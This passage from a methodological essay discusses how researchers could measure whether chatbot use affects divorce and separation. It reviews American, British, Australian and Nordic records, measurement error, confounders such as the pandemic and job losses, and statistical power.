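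Measures based on jobs have a different problem, which is that AI can affect a marriage through work even if neither spouse mentions the marriage to a chatbot. Blank and colleagues cite research finding that workers more exposed to generative AI work longer hours and have less leisure. Long hours, higher pay and the fear of redundancy can all affect whether a couple stays together. A study based on occupations could therefore estimate AI's overall effect on marriages, but not the effect of talking to chatbots.

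### People who start using AI at different times

Another approach is to compare people who have started using AI with people who will start later. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) drew on the desktop browsing of nearly 1.2 million people and selected 2,041 who browsed regularly and had used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks by late 2023. They left out people who never took up chatbots because those people may differ in other ways. They compared each week's new users with people who had not started yet, as in Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. About 20 weeks after people started using chatbots, their use of search engines was down by more than a fifth.

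The method assumes parallel trends. It also assumes no anticipation, which means that people don't change their behaviour because they are going to start using AI later. Both assumptions are fairly plausible for search engines. Few people would search less because they were going to discover ChatGPT two months later. Searches also declined gradually, and only after people started using chatbots. Padilla and colleagues also controlled for visits to email, shopping and news sites, so that a general increase in time online would not be mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

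For break-ups, both assumptions are much weaker. Someone may start using a chatbot the week after a terrible argument. Someone who has already decided to leave may open ChatGPT for the first time to ask about custody, months before the separation appears in any record. The chatbot would then seem to have caused the separation. Checking for differences in earlier separations would not expose this, because everyone in the study would still be with their partner when they started. Inviting randomly selected couples to use a chatbot would avoid these problems.

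The sample is also far too small. If all 2,041 people were married and divorced at the average American rate, the study would include about 29 divorces a year.

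## Records of divorce, separation and AI use

Official records cover far more couples than any panel of chatbot users. But most of them give the date a marriage legally ended, which can be years after the couple separated, and none shows whether either partner used AI.

| Record | Unit | Coverage | Delay before publication | Main flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US vital statistics | Divorces, by state | 45 states and Washington, D.C. | About 16 months for final state figures | Some states miss many divorces |
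| American Community Survey | People who say they divorced in the past 12 months | A sample from every state | About 9 months | Imprecise for small states |
| Court applications, England and Wales | Applications for divorce | All | 3 months | No home address |
| Office for National Statistics series | Final orders | All in England and Wales | 9 to 12 months, as planned from 2027 | No breakdown by area or age |
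| Australian series | Divorces | All | 7 months | Comes years after separation |
| Nordic and Dutch registers | Residents, linked to their spouses | Nearly everyone | A few months, longer for research access | Unmarried couples are partly guesswork |

### American counts and the American survey

The federal government stopped collecting detailed records of individual divorces in January 1996, according to CDC's *Marriages and Divorces*. Most states still send in totals, which don't include ages, wedding dates or separation dates. California, Hawaii, Indiana, Minnesota and New Mexico don't report divorces at all, according to the legal-services company Marble. About one in six Americans lives in those five states. The lack of data from California is a particular problem because people there use Claude unusually heavily. The final state figures for 2024 came out in May 2026, according to Tsai's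 *CDC "Stats of the States"* (2026).

The states that do report may miss many divorces. Kennedy and Ruggles (2014), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Count*, compared those states' counts with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and found that the survey's refined divorce rate was about 15 per cent higher. They trust the survey more, partly because the gap was smaller in states with good electronic records. The estimated decline in divorce also depends on the source. The refined rate fell by 21 per cent between 1980 and 2008 in the official counts, but by 2 per cent if the survey's figure is used for 2008.

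A change in the share of divorces that a state records can bias an estimate in per cent, though a constant share would not. If a state records 90 per cent of its divorces one year and 85 per cent the next, its recorded divorces will fall by 5.6 per cent even if the actual number stays the same. That fall is about as large as the estimated effect of the unilateral divorce laws, and state and year fixed effects would not remove it. Kennedy and Ruggles saw signs of this problem in Texas, Illinois and Ohio.

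The American Community Survey avoids it by asking people directly. It samples more than 3 million addresses and has asked since 2008 whether people divorced in the past 12 months, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025). Interviews take place throughout the year, so someone who answers in January 2025 is mostly describing 2024, and on average half of the period that the 2025 survey covers falls in 2024. If divorce jumped on 1 January 2025, the 2025 survey would show half of the jump and the 2026 survey all of it. In an event study, the effect would then appear to take two years to build up, although it was immediate.

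The state estimates are also imprecise. Westrick-Payne puts Wyoming's refined rate for 2024 at 18.7, with a margin of error of 5.6, so the true figure could easily be 14 or 24. People also get dates wrong. Kennedy and Ruggles note that in a 2006 trial of the question, 7.8 per cent of the 176 women who reported a divorce in the past year had not received a final decree in that time. Others presumably left out divorces they should have reported.

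The two sources do agree about large changes. Marino's *Divorce Rate in the U.S.* (2022) reports that official divorce counts from 35 states fell by 12 per cent during the pandemic, and that the survey showed a parallel fall. The Census Bureau once proposed dropping the survey's marriage and divorce questions, but kept them after a campaign that included BGSU's *SAVE MARRIAGE in the American Community Survey*.

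### Court records in England, Wales and Australia

Divorce applications are the earliest official sign of a change. The Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026), published less than three months after the end of 2025, gives 109,184 applications in England and Wales for that year, 1 per cent fewer than in 2024. Applications in the first quarter of 2026 were 5 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Today's Family Lawyer (2026). These figures show no boom in divorce, although applications might have fallen further without chatbots.

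The number of final orders, which legally end a marriage, depends on how fast the courts work as well as on how many couples decide to divorce. Between October and December 2025, courts granted 18 per cent more final orders than a year earlier while applications fell by 5 per cent, so anyone looking only at orders would have concluded that divorce was rising sharply.

The application records also show whether one spouse applied alone. The share of sole applications fell by two percentage points over that year, to 73 per cent. It might have risen if chatbots were making quarrels harder to resolve by taking one side. The fall is weak evidence against such an effect, because joint applications have only been possible since 2022 and couples may still be learning about them.

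Neither series allows a comparison between regions with high and low AI use. ONS receives no information on where divorcing couples live (ONS, 2026), and the courts stopped collecting their ages in 2020. Court location is no substitute, because 11 main centres have handled divorces since 2015, as ONS explained in reply to a freedom of information request. ONS does group divorces by year of marriage, which would help to separate effects on existing marriages from effects on who marries, but those tables assume that everyone who divorces in England and Wales also married there.

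The Australian records include ages, states and the dates of separation and divorce. Comparisons with years before 2021 are unreliable because the Australian Bureau of Statistics attributes part of 2021's high total of 56,244 divorces to administrative changes at the courts. Australian law requires 12 months of separation before a divorce, according to Justice Family Lawyers, so everyone who divorced there in 2025 had separated by the end of 2024. Separations caused by chatbots in 2025 therefore cannot explain that year's 4.1 per cent rise in divorces.

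### Registers that follow every couple

Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands keep population registers that record each resident's marriages, divorces and changes of address under a personal number. Researchers with permission can follow every married couple from the wedding until divorce, death or emigration, and can add data on income, jobs and children from other official records. Norwegian couples normally separate legally for a year before they divorce, and the register also records the date of separation.

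Statistical offices have to guess which unmarried people are couples. Statistics Denmark counts a man and a woman without a child together as cohabiting if they share an address with no other adults, are not close relatives and are less than 15 years apart in age. Some flatmates meet these conditions, and when one of them moves out, the data show a break-up. Couples who live apart are not counted. Registers are still the best available records of outcomes, because an address change can reveal a separation long before a divorce decree does and almost nobody drops out of the data.

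### From estrangement to a published decree

When a marriage ends, the couple usually become estranged, then one of them moves out, someone files for divorce and a court grants it. Suppose a relationship in England starts to break down on 1 January 2025, the couple separate on 1 July, and one of them applies for a divorce on 1 January 2026. The six-month gaps are assumptions. The median time from application to final order was 38 weeks in late 2025, so the couple would get their final order on 24 September 2026. The mean was 65 weeks, but a few very old cases inflate it.

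This is when the couple would appear in published figures. The last two rows show an American couple whose decree has the same date.

| Record | Publication |
| --- | --- |
| Application, Ministry of Justice | June 2026 |
| Final order, Ministry of Justice | Late December 2026 |
| Final order, ONS | September to December 2027 |
| American Community Survey | Partly in autumn 2027, mostly in autumn 2028 |
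| Final US state counts | About May 2028 |

As of early December 2026, only the first of these figures has been published. Some couples move faster: the English procedure takes a minimum of about 26 weeks, so a spouse who applied in January 2025 could be divorced by July. The statistics may therefore already include some of the divorces that chatbots contributed to in 2025, but probably not most of them.

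The delay is longer in Australia. The median time from marriage to separation and the median time from marriage to divorce are four years apart there, a gap that has barely changed since 2021. But this gap is only a rough guide to how long couples wait to divorce after separating. For example, if three couples separate after 5, 9 and 12 years of marriage and divorce after 6, 13 and 14, the medians are 9 and 13, four years apart, but the couples waited one, four and two years, a median of two.

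If the average wait is nevertheless four years, and couples divorce at a steady rate once the compulsory year is over, the share of separated couples who have divorced after *t* years is

1 − e^(−(*t* − 1)/3), for *t* greater than 1

If chatbots caused extra separations spread evenly over 2025, about 15 per cent of the couples involved would have divorced by the end of 2026, 39 per cent by the end of 2027 and 56 per cent by the end of 2028. The Bureau releases its figures about seven months after each year ends, so it would be the middle of 2029 before they included divorces for more than half of the couples. Even then, those divorces would be spread over three years of figures and mixed with divorces from separations in other years.

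### Couples who never marry

Jennings notes that more than three quarters of Americans aged 38 to 43 have lived with a partner they were not married to. In England and Wales, the number of people who live together without a legal partnership has grown over the past decade, according to Family Law's *Marriage rates continue to decline as cohabitation becomes more common* (2026). Courts don't record these couples' separations, and dating couples leave even fewer records. Young adults use chatbots more than older people and are less likely to be married, so divorce statistics could miss a large part of any effect chatbots have on relationship stability.

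Repeated surveys of the same people can record these break-ups. How Couples Meet and Stay Together, an American study led by the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld, began with 4,002 adults in 2009 and drew a new sample of 3,510 in 2017. Participants report how they met their partners and whether they are still together. The new sample's follow-ups in 2020 and 2022 came before ChatGPT, so they can show how often couples parted before chatbots were common, but they have no data on AI use.

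The German panel pairfam started in 2008 with about 12,400 people from three age groups, who were interviewed every year. It has since become part of FReDA, which recruited about 38,000 people aged 18 to 49 in 2021 and surveys them twice a year. Both also invite partners to take part, which is useful because one partner may not know what the other asks a chatbot. Understanding Society began in Britain in 2009 with about 40,000 households. Its researchers try to interview every adult in those households each year and to follow people who move out. FReDA and Understanding Society are still running, but neither appears to include a regular question about whether people discuss their relationship with a chatbot. A general question about AI use would be a poor substitute, since most use has nothing to do with relationships.

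Adding the question now would still be worthwhile, because people would report their chatbot use while still together, before either partner had a break-up to explain. The main weakness of any panel is that people often stop answering after they separate and move. If 10 per cent of couples who stay together drop out and 40 per cent of those who separate do, a true separation rate of 5 per cent will look like 3.4 per cent. Comparing chatbot users with non-users is misleading if separated users drop out at a different rate from separated non-users.

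### Records of AI use

Four kinds of record show how much people use AI, but each is a poor measure of how much they use it for relationship matters.

- **Company reports.** Anthropic's state figures come from real use rather than people's memories, but they cover one company's products. A state can also rank high because its programmers use Claude all day.
- **Browsing panels.** The panels that Blank and colleagues and Padilla and colleagues used give the exact time of each visit to a chatbot's website. They show neither what people asked nor what they did on their phones.
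- **Surveys.** A survey can ask directly whether someone has talked to a chatbot about their partner. But people forget, and some will hide it, particularly if the partner is in the room.
- **Donated chat logs.** These contain what the user asked and how the chatbot replied, so they could show whether it took one side. Few people will hand over such conversations, though, and those who do can delete the worst ones first. A log from ChatGPT also leaves out anything the person asked Claude.

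Sorting the logs also introduces errors, because conversations about relationships are rare (about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's sample). Suppose an automatic classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag about 500, so 44 per cent of the flagged conversations would be about something else.

### How random error shrinks an estimate

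Random error in a measure of AI use pulls the estimated effect towards zero, which economists call attenuation. Some lighter users are recorded as heavy users by mistake, but their risk of separating is still that of lighter users. Grouping them with true heavy users makes the effect of heavy use look smaller than it is.

Let *X* be a couple's true number of relationship conversations a month, and let the recorded number be *X* + *u*. If the error *u* is unrelated both to *X* and to whatever else affects the couple's chance of separating, a simple regression in a large sample gives

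estimated effect = true effect × Var(*X*) ÷ [Var(*X*) + Var(*u*)]

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose that true use has a standard deviation of two conversations a month and so does the error. Both variances are 4, and the fraction is 4 ÷ 8, or one half. If each extra monthly conversation really raised a couple's yearly chance of separating by 0.2 percentage points, the study would report 0.1.

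Couple fixed effects make the problem worse, because they remove lasting differences in use but leave the errors. Suppose that a couple's true use has a correlation of 0.75 from one year to the next, while the errors are independent from year to year. Between two years, the variance of the change in true use is 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 2, and the variance of the change in the error is 2 × 4 = 8. The fraction drops to 2 ÷ 10 and the estimate to 0.04. A researcher who controlled for the differences between couples could therefore wrongly conclude that chatbots have almost no effect.

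Researchers could correct for errors in the number of logged conversations by using the same couples' survey answers as an instrument for it. This works only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. They would be related if a couple talked to a chatbot that neither measure covers, because both would miss those conversations.

If a study assigns every couple in a region the region's true average use, its linear estimate of the average's effect is less precise but not attenuated, because couples' differences from the average cancel out. The estimate is attenuated if the average itself is wrong, as it may be when the study has to rely on Claude data to represent all chatbots.

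Some errors push the estimate up instead. Asking people about their AI use after a break-up tends to exaggerate the effect of that use, because a man whose wife has just left may search his memory for causes and recall evenings she spent with ChatGPT that a man whose marriage survived would have forgotten.

### Linking chats to registers

The ideal study would combine the detail of chat logs with the coverage of a population register. A national statistical office, or another body that both users and companies trust, could join them in four steps:

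1. Adults agree to take part while they are in a relationship, and say which chatbots they use.
2. Software on the user's own device turns the chat history into monthly counts, such as how many conversations concerned the partner and in how many the chatbot took the user's side. The text stays on the device.
3. The trusted body matches the counts to the person's register entry and replaces the personal number with a code.
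4. Researchers analyse the coded data on a secure system, and staff check the results before they leave it.

With this arrangement, the AI company would not learn who divorced, and the researchers would see neither names nor conversations. The register would also cover everyone who refused. Researchers could check whether participants were already separating more or less often than similar couples before the study, and reweight the sample if they were. Reweighting can't correct for differences that the register does not record, such as how often a couple argue. The link would also not solve the selection problem, so researchers would still need a random offer or one of the other comparisons.

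Getting consent is harder than solving the technical problems, because a wife who agrees to share her own conversations may also reveal her husband's drinking, affair or depression. Under European data protection law, these details are his personal data too, and information about health or sex life has extra protection. The law allows some research without everyone's consent, but only with safeguards such as coded data and strict limits on what researchers collect.

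Asking the husband for permission would reveal that his wife discusses him with a chatbot, which could start the quarrel the study is meant to measure. If he is violent and she is planning to leave, the request could put her in danger. Requiring both partners to agree would also exclude many couples whose relationships are failing.

Turning the text into counts on the user's device reduces the risk to the partner but does not remove it. A divorce record covers both spouses, and in a small town the months of the wedding and divorce may be enough to identify them. The trusted body would have to withhold results for small groups and give researchers less precise dates. Less precise dates would make it harder to tell whether the conversations came before or after the separation. Spouses in a contested divorce might also try to obtain the records through a court, so the study would need legal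 protection against such demands before it collected any data.

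## Other causes that could be mistaken for an effect of AI

Spain had 80,785 divorces in 2025, 2.7 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Los divorcios bajan un 2,7% en 2025* (2026). In Australia, divorces rose by 4.1 per cent that year. People in both countries could use the same chatbots, so access to chatbots cannot by itself explain why divorces fell in Spain and rose in Australia.

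Another cause biases a comparison between places only if it is related to how much people there use AI. In a simple regression on a large sample,

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the other cause on divorce) × (difference in the other cause that goes with one more unit of AI use)

Suppose AI adds 0.2 divorces per 1,000 married women in a high-use city. Suppose also that rents there rise by £100 a month more than elsewhere, which prevents 0.3 divorces per 1,000 because some couples can't afford two homes. Comparing the city with others without accounting for rent would give an estimated effect of −0.1 per 1,000, so AI would seem to reduce divorce.

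### The pandemic

Divorces fell during the pandemic, by 12 per cent in the official counts of 35 American states. If a state's rate fell by that much, from 15.0 per 1,000 married women to 13.2 in 2020, and later returned to 15.0, a study using 2020 as its baseline would find a rise of nearly 14 per cent as chatbots spread. A court backlog cleared after ChatGPT's release can also make AI seem to raise divorce, while one cleared earlier can make the baseline too high, so that AI seems to lower divorce, as could happen with Australia's inflated count for 2021. Researchers can check for both errors by using the years before 2020 as the baseline and by counting applications or separations instead of final orders.

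Postponed weddings affect divorce for longer. Suppose that 50,000 couples who would have married in 2020 waited until 2022. Suppose also that couples have a 0.5 per cent chance of divorcing in each of the first two calendar years after the wedding year, and a 2 per cent chance in each later year:

| Divorces among these couples | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If they had married in 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
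| Because they married in 2022 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |

Divorces jump by 750 in 2025, just as lawyers begin to blame chatbots, although no marriage has become more fragile. Some engaged couples will also have broken up while lockdowns delayed their weddings, so the couples who did marry may be more stable than usual, which would bias an estimate of AI's effect downwards. Comparing couples the same number of years after their weddings removes the jump, and comparing couples who married before and after the lockdowns would show whether the later marriages are different.

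### Housing costs, divorce law and who is married

High living costs tend to hide any harm that AI does to marriages, because couples put off divorces they can't afford. Forshaw links the record length of marriages that end in divorce in England and Wales to financial strain, and describes couples turning to therapy and forgiving affairs. If money becomes less tight, the delayed divorces could happen at around the same time and be mistaken for an effect of AI. Researchers can check for this by comparing heavy and light users within the same housing market, or by looking at couples who can afford to separate, such as renters without children. If chatbots damage relationships, the effect should be at least as visible among those couples.

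A new divorce law usually biases the estimated effect of AI upwards in the country that passes it. No-fault divorce, introduced in England and Wales in April 2022, would do this in a study that compared 2022 with 2023. If the country that changed its law is the comparison group, the bias is downwards. Researchers can check for the effect of the English reform by comparing with Scotland, which has its own divorce law that did not change in April 2022 and which got ChatGPT at the same time. If divorces jump in England and Wales but not in Scotland, chatbots are unlikely to be the cause.

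Graduates divorce less than other married people, so their growing share of the married population lowers the divorce rate. They also use chatbots more, so a region that attracts graduates could have rising AI use and falling divorce even if neither affects the other. Researchers can adjust for this shift by calculating the divorce rate for each age and education group, then averaging the rates, weighting each by the group's share of married people in 2019.

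The number of weddings also affects how many couples can divorce later. The American marriage rate was 6.3 per 1,000 people in 2024, compared with 6.1 in 2019, according to Jennings. Australia had 118,804 marriages in 2025, 2,040 fewer than the year before, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *7 interesting stats about Australian marriages and divorces in 2025* (2026).

### Other technologies with the same users

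People who talk to chatbots every day probably also spend more time than average on dating apps, social media and video, so a study could mistake the effects of those technologies for an effect of chatbots. This could make chatbots appear to reduce or increase divorce, because in American counties more dating-app activity was associated with less divorce, and the growth of Facebook with more.

The best check is to see whether the break-up rate changed in the same way among people who use phones and apps just as heavily but do not use chatbots. Myers and Hooper made a similar check with the coverage of rival phone companies. Researchers could also group people by their phone and app use in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and allow each group's break-up rate to change by a different amount in each later year. They would then be comparing chatbot users with non-users who had similar phone and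 app habits beforehand.

### How earlier shocks to jobs affected marriage

Import competition and industrial robots changed people's earnings but not the relationship advice they received, so they are useful precedents for how AI could affect marriage through work.

In *When Work Disappears* (2019), Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2014 in 722 commuting zones, local labour markets that together cover the mainland United States. They used a shift-share design, measuring each zone's exposure as the growth of Chinese imports in each industry, weighted by that industry's share of local jobs in 1990. American demand for a product could affect both imports and local jobs, so they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument. They also split each zone's exposure into male and female components, based on the share of men and women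 in each industry.

One unit of exposure was roughly the average rise over a decade. It lowered the share of adults aged 18 to 39 with a manufacturing job by 1.06 percentage points, and cut men's median yearly earnings by $445 relative to women's. The table gives the effect on the marital status of women in that age group, in percentage points:

| | Whole shock | Shock to men's jobs | Shock to women's jobs |
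| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Married | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 |
| Widowed, divorced or separated | −0.21 | −0.66 | +0.29 |
| Never married | +1.16 | +4.23 | −2.32 |

Marriage fell when import competition eliminated men's jobs and rose when it eliminated women's. This fits Becker's theory that couples gain more from marriage when one partner earns much more than the other and they divide paid work and housework accordingly. But import competition lowered men's earnings both in absolute terms and relative to women's, and Autor and colleagues could not tell which of the two declines mattered more.

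The share of women who were widowed, divorced or separated fell because fewer women had married, so the fall does not mean that marriages became more secure. In 1990, 53.05 per cent of the age group were married and 12.11 per cent were widowed, divorced or separated, which is 18.6 per cent of all women who had ever married. That proportion is still 18.6 per cent after applying the effect of one unit of exposure to both figures.

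Industrial robots seem to have affected marital status differently. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, followed 741 commuting zones from 2005 to 2016. They used the same kind of exposure measure, with robots per worker in place of imports, and the spread of robots in nine European countries as an instrument. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers, had these effects on people aged 16 to 50:

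- The share who were divorced rose by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 9.8 per cent, an increase of 9 per cent.
- The share living with an unmarried partner rose by 0.4 points from 3.9 per cent, an increase of 10 per cent.
- The share who were married fell by 0.4 points from 41.2 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

Men's incomes fell by 5.8 per cent and women's by a statistically insignificant 1.6 per cent, although employment rose for both. Anelli and colleagues think robots replaced well-paid factory work while jobs grew in lower-paid services.

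An increase of 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers is also large. The national figure rose by only 1.1 between 2005 and 2016, which would correspond to an increase of about half a percentage point in the share divorced. The result does not show that more couples divorced each year, because the survey had no question about recent divorces until 2008. The shares divorced and cohabiting could both rise with no extra divorces if more divorced people moved in with new partners instead of marrying them.

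The result was similar among people who had not moved house in the previous year, when Anelli and colleagues controlled for import competition, and when they left out the electronics industry, which contributed most to the estimate. Later exposure to robots also did not predict changes in marriage or divorce between 1980 and 1990. But that test does not cover the years from 1990 to 2005, and the study period includes a housing crash and a deep recession that hit some industrial areas much harder than others.

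The results do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies looked at different ages and years, and Autor and colleagues counted widows together with divorced women. Both are reasons not to assume that job losses simply lead to more divorces. The studies suggest that if AI mostly reduced men's earnings, there would be fewer marriages and perhaps more divorced people, while marriage could rise if it mostly reduced women's earnings.

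### Missing office jobs

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The groups found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from pre-pandemic growth. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that employers were failing to hire white-collar workers rather than laying them off. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share across the economy barely changed.

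The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million that the trend from 2005 to 2019 predicts. It has no comparison group, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic as possible causes. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, insurance, information and business services from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Few employers could have replaced staff with it so quickly, which suggests that at least the early losses had another cause.

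Comparing graduates with each other gives better evidence. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) worked out which jobs people with each college major usually took soon after graduating, and how many of the tasks in those jobs AI could do. It estimates that, for the most exposed graduates, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* disputes that AI exposure is behind the weak job market for graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen slightly over three years, but it was higher in 2017.

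If employers are mainly failing to hire young people, most of those affected are probably single. The most likely result is later marriage, which would eventually lower the crude divorce rate and make the married population older. The effect on existing couples may be small nationally. If the missing jobs left 600,000 married people out of work and their yearly risk of divorce rose by half, from 14 to 21 per 1,000, there would be 4,200 more divorces a year, less than half a per cent of the American total. The effect could be several times larger in a city that depends on office work, and such a city is also likely to have many chatbot users.

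### When effects on jobs belong in the answer

Whether a study should count divorces caused by AI's effect on jobs depends on the question it is meant to answer. Suppose that in regions exposed to AI, conversations with chatbots prevent 0.1 divorces per 1,000 married women, while AI's effect on jobs adds 0.3. A sound comparison with unexposed regions would find 0.2 extra divorces per 1,000. That is the right figure for a government that wants to know how AI as a whole affects families, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to discuss their marriage with ChatGPT, because the conversations themselves reduced divorce.

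Divorces that follow job losses could be mistaken for an effect of AI even when AI did not cause the job losses. For example, high interest rates might lead companies to hire fewer office workers, and any resulting divorces might be concentrated in places where people use AI heavily. To check for this, researchers could compare regions that had similar shares of industries sensitive to interest rates in 2019 but differ in their exposure to AI.

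To separate the effect of AI conversations on relationships from the effect of AI on jobs, researchers need something that changes only one of them. A change to a companion app, or a random offer of a relationship chatbot, would alter what people hear about their relationship without altering their employment. Retired couples are also informative because neither partner has a job to lose, though they may use chatbots differently from couples in their thirties.

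### Controlling for something that AI changes

Comparing only people with the same employment status is not a reliable way to remove the effect of AI on jobs. If AI has already changed who is employed, the people being compared are no longer alike. Economists call employment status a "bad control" in this case.

Suppose that two regions each have 1,000 married workers, of whom 100 drink heavily. Heavy drinkers have a 5 per cent chance of divorcing in a year and everyone else has a 1 per cent chance. Neither AI nor losing a job has any effect on divorce. In the region without AI, 20 per cent of the drinkers and 2 per cent of the others lose their jobs. In the other region, AI costs a further 10 per cent of each group their jobs. These are the divorces per 1,000 workers:

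| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost their job | 31 | 19 |
| Kept their job | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| All workers | 14 | 14 |

The bottom row correctly shows no effect. A researcher who compares only people who lost their jobs would conclude that AI prevents many divorces, because more than half of those people are heavy drinkers without AI, while with AI most of them lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to drinking. Controlling for drinking as well would remove the error, but records rarely include everything that affects both work and marriage.

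Controlling for how happy couples are after they start using a chatbot creates the same problem. It can also remove part of the effect being studied, because a chatbot that ends marriages would probably make people unhappy first. The trends in Friedberg's regressions were bad controls for this second reason, since they absorbed part of the divorce laws' effect. Even dividing divorces by the number of married people is risky if AI changes who marries.

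Control variables are safer when their values date from before the technology. In one version of his analysis, Wolfers let divorce trends vary with the share of each state's residents who had ever divorced by the 1950 census, which the laws of the 1970s could not have changed. A study of chatbots could use jobs, incomes and marital happiness in 2021 in the same way.

### Effects on partners and neighbours

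Most comparisons assume that one person's AI use does not affect anyone in the comparison group. When it does, statisticians call this interference. Interference is unavoidable within couples because both partners go through the same break-up.

Suppose that exactly one partner uses a chatbot in 800 of 1,000 couples, neither partner does in the other 200, and use by one partner raises a couple's yearly risk of divorce from 14 to 24 per 1,000. Researchers who compare individuals would find that users divorce at 24 per 1,000 and non-users at an average of 20.7, because 800 of the 1,200 non-users are married to users. They would therefore estimate an effect of 3.3 per 1,000 instead of 10. Researchers can avoid this error by treating the couple as the unit and distinguishing couples in which neither partner, one partner or both use a chatbot. For the same reason, a randomized trial should assign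 chatbots to couples rather than to individuals.

A divorce law in one state can also affect divorce in others. Wolfers thought that unilateral divorce in one state might reduce the stigma of divorce in other states, make it easier for divorced people there to find a new partner, and encourage judges there to apply stricter laws more leniently. If these changes raised divorce rates in neighbouring states after a delay, the law's long-run effect could look negative. When he checked, he found less divorce near states that had reformed, particularly where the law had not yet changed. He pointed out, however, that this check could not detect a change in attitudes that spread across the whole country.

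Chatbots could change attitudes in a similar way. If people see friends or strangers online leave their partners after advice from ChatGPT, they may become more willing to leave without consulting a chatbot themselves. Researchers could compare high-use places with low-use neighbours and with similar low-use places far away. A larger effect in the distant comparison would suggest that the neighbours had also changed. But a video about a divorce can reach the whole country in a day, and neither comparison would detect a change in attitudes that happened everywhere at once, because the statistical model attributes changes shared by all places to the year.

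### Checks, from false dates to marriage cohorts

A researcher could first test for an effect before the technology existed, as Bellou did for broadband. The test could relate each region's AI use in 2025 to changes in divorce between 2014 and 2019. A clear relationship would mean that divorce was already changing differently in high-use regions. Autor and colleagues ran such a test and found that later import competition did not predict job losses in the 1980s. In the 1970s it predicted job gains, because labour-intensive factories were still expanding in some regions. For chatbots, the test period should exclude 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic could produce a difference by itself.

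Researchers can also check outcomes that AI should not affect. Australian records include separation dates, so researchers could count divorces since 2023 among couples who separated before ChatGPT's release, and whose separations chatbots therefore did not cause. If these divorces rise more in high-use areas, the likely causes are courts, money or cheaper paperwork, not advice that ended relationships. Choosing an outcome requires care, because technologies can have unexpected effects. Even deaths may be an unsafe choice, since Autor and colleagues found that one unit of import competition added 64 more deaths among young men than among young women, per 100,000 adults of each sex, over a decade.

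Groups that seldom use AI can reveal local causes that affect everyone. Suppose that divorce among couples under 40 rises by 0.6 per 1,000 more in high-use regions than in low-use ones, while among couples over 75 it rises by 0.4 more. A local cause such as faster courts probably explains the 0.4, which leaves

0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

as the estimate for AI. This calculation, a triple difference, works only if the local cause affects both age groups equally. It would not remove a shortage of office jobs, which affects young couples and hardly touches retired ones. And if older couples do respond to chatbots, perhaps through their children's advice, subtracting their change removes part of the true effect.

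The last comparison is between couples who married before chatbots and those who married after. AI cannot have influenced who married in 2017, so it could only have affected those couples during the marriage. A study could compare their divorces in 2023 to 2025, six to eight years after the wedding, with divorces in 2017 to 2019 among couples who married in 2011. The difference would point to AI only if it were larger in high-use regions. If the effect appears only among couples who married in 2023 or later, AI has more likely changed who marries, or how well they know each other when they do. Couples who married in 2023 will not reach six years of marriage until 2029.

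## How large an effect must be before it can be detected

A comparison can avoid every bias described so far and still be too imprecise to answer the question. The precision it needs depends on how much chatbots could change the divorce rate, which depends on how many couples they affect and how strongly those couples respond.

### Exposure multiplied by effect

Suppose that a share *s* of married couples is exposed to some kind of chatbot use, that every couple would have a divorce hazard of *h* without it, and that exposure changes the hazard by a proportion *r*. The average hazard becomes

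*s* × *h*(1 + *r*) + (1 − *s*) × *h* = *h*(1 + *s* × *r*)

so

proportional change in the divorce rate = share of couples exposed × proportional change in their hazard

If 10 per cent of couples are exposed and their hazard of divorce rises by 20 per cent, the national divorce rate rises by 2 per cent. On a crude rate of 2.3 per 1,000 people, that is an increase of 0.046 per 1,000. Both the share of couples exposed and the rise in their hazard are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. With 10 per cent of couples exposed, their hazard would have to double to raise the national rate by 10 per cent.

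If the exposed couples were already more likely to divorce, *s* should be their share of the divorces that would have happened without the exposure. For example, if they are 10 per cent of couples but account for 30 per cent of those divorces, a 20 per cent rise in their hazard adds 6 per cent to the national divorce rate.

The effect is even smaller in a comparison between places, because the comparison picks up only the difference in exposure. If 12.5 per cent of couples are exposed in one group of states and 7.5 per cent in another, the gap between their divorce rates is 1 per cent, or 0.023 per 1,000. That is about a tenth of the effect Wolfers estimated for the divorce laws.

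### The minimum detectable effect

Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed describing a study's precision by its minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest true effect that would have a stated probability, usually 80 per cent, of producing a statistically significant estimate, usually at the 5 per cent level.

An estimate is significant at that level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would miss it, because their estimates would fall on the low side by chance. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80 per cent of studies to find it, so

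minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

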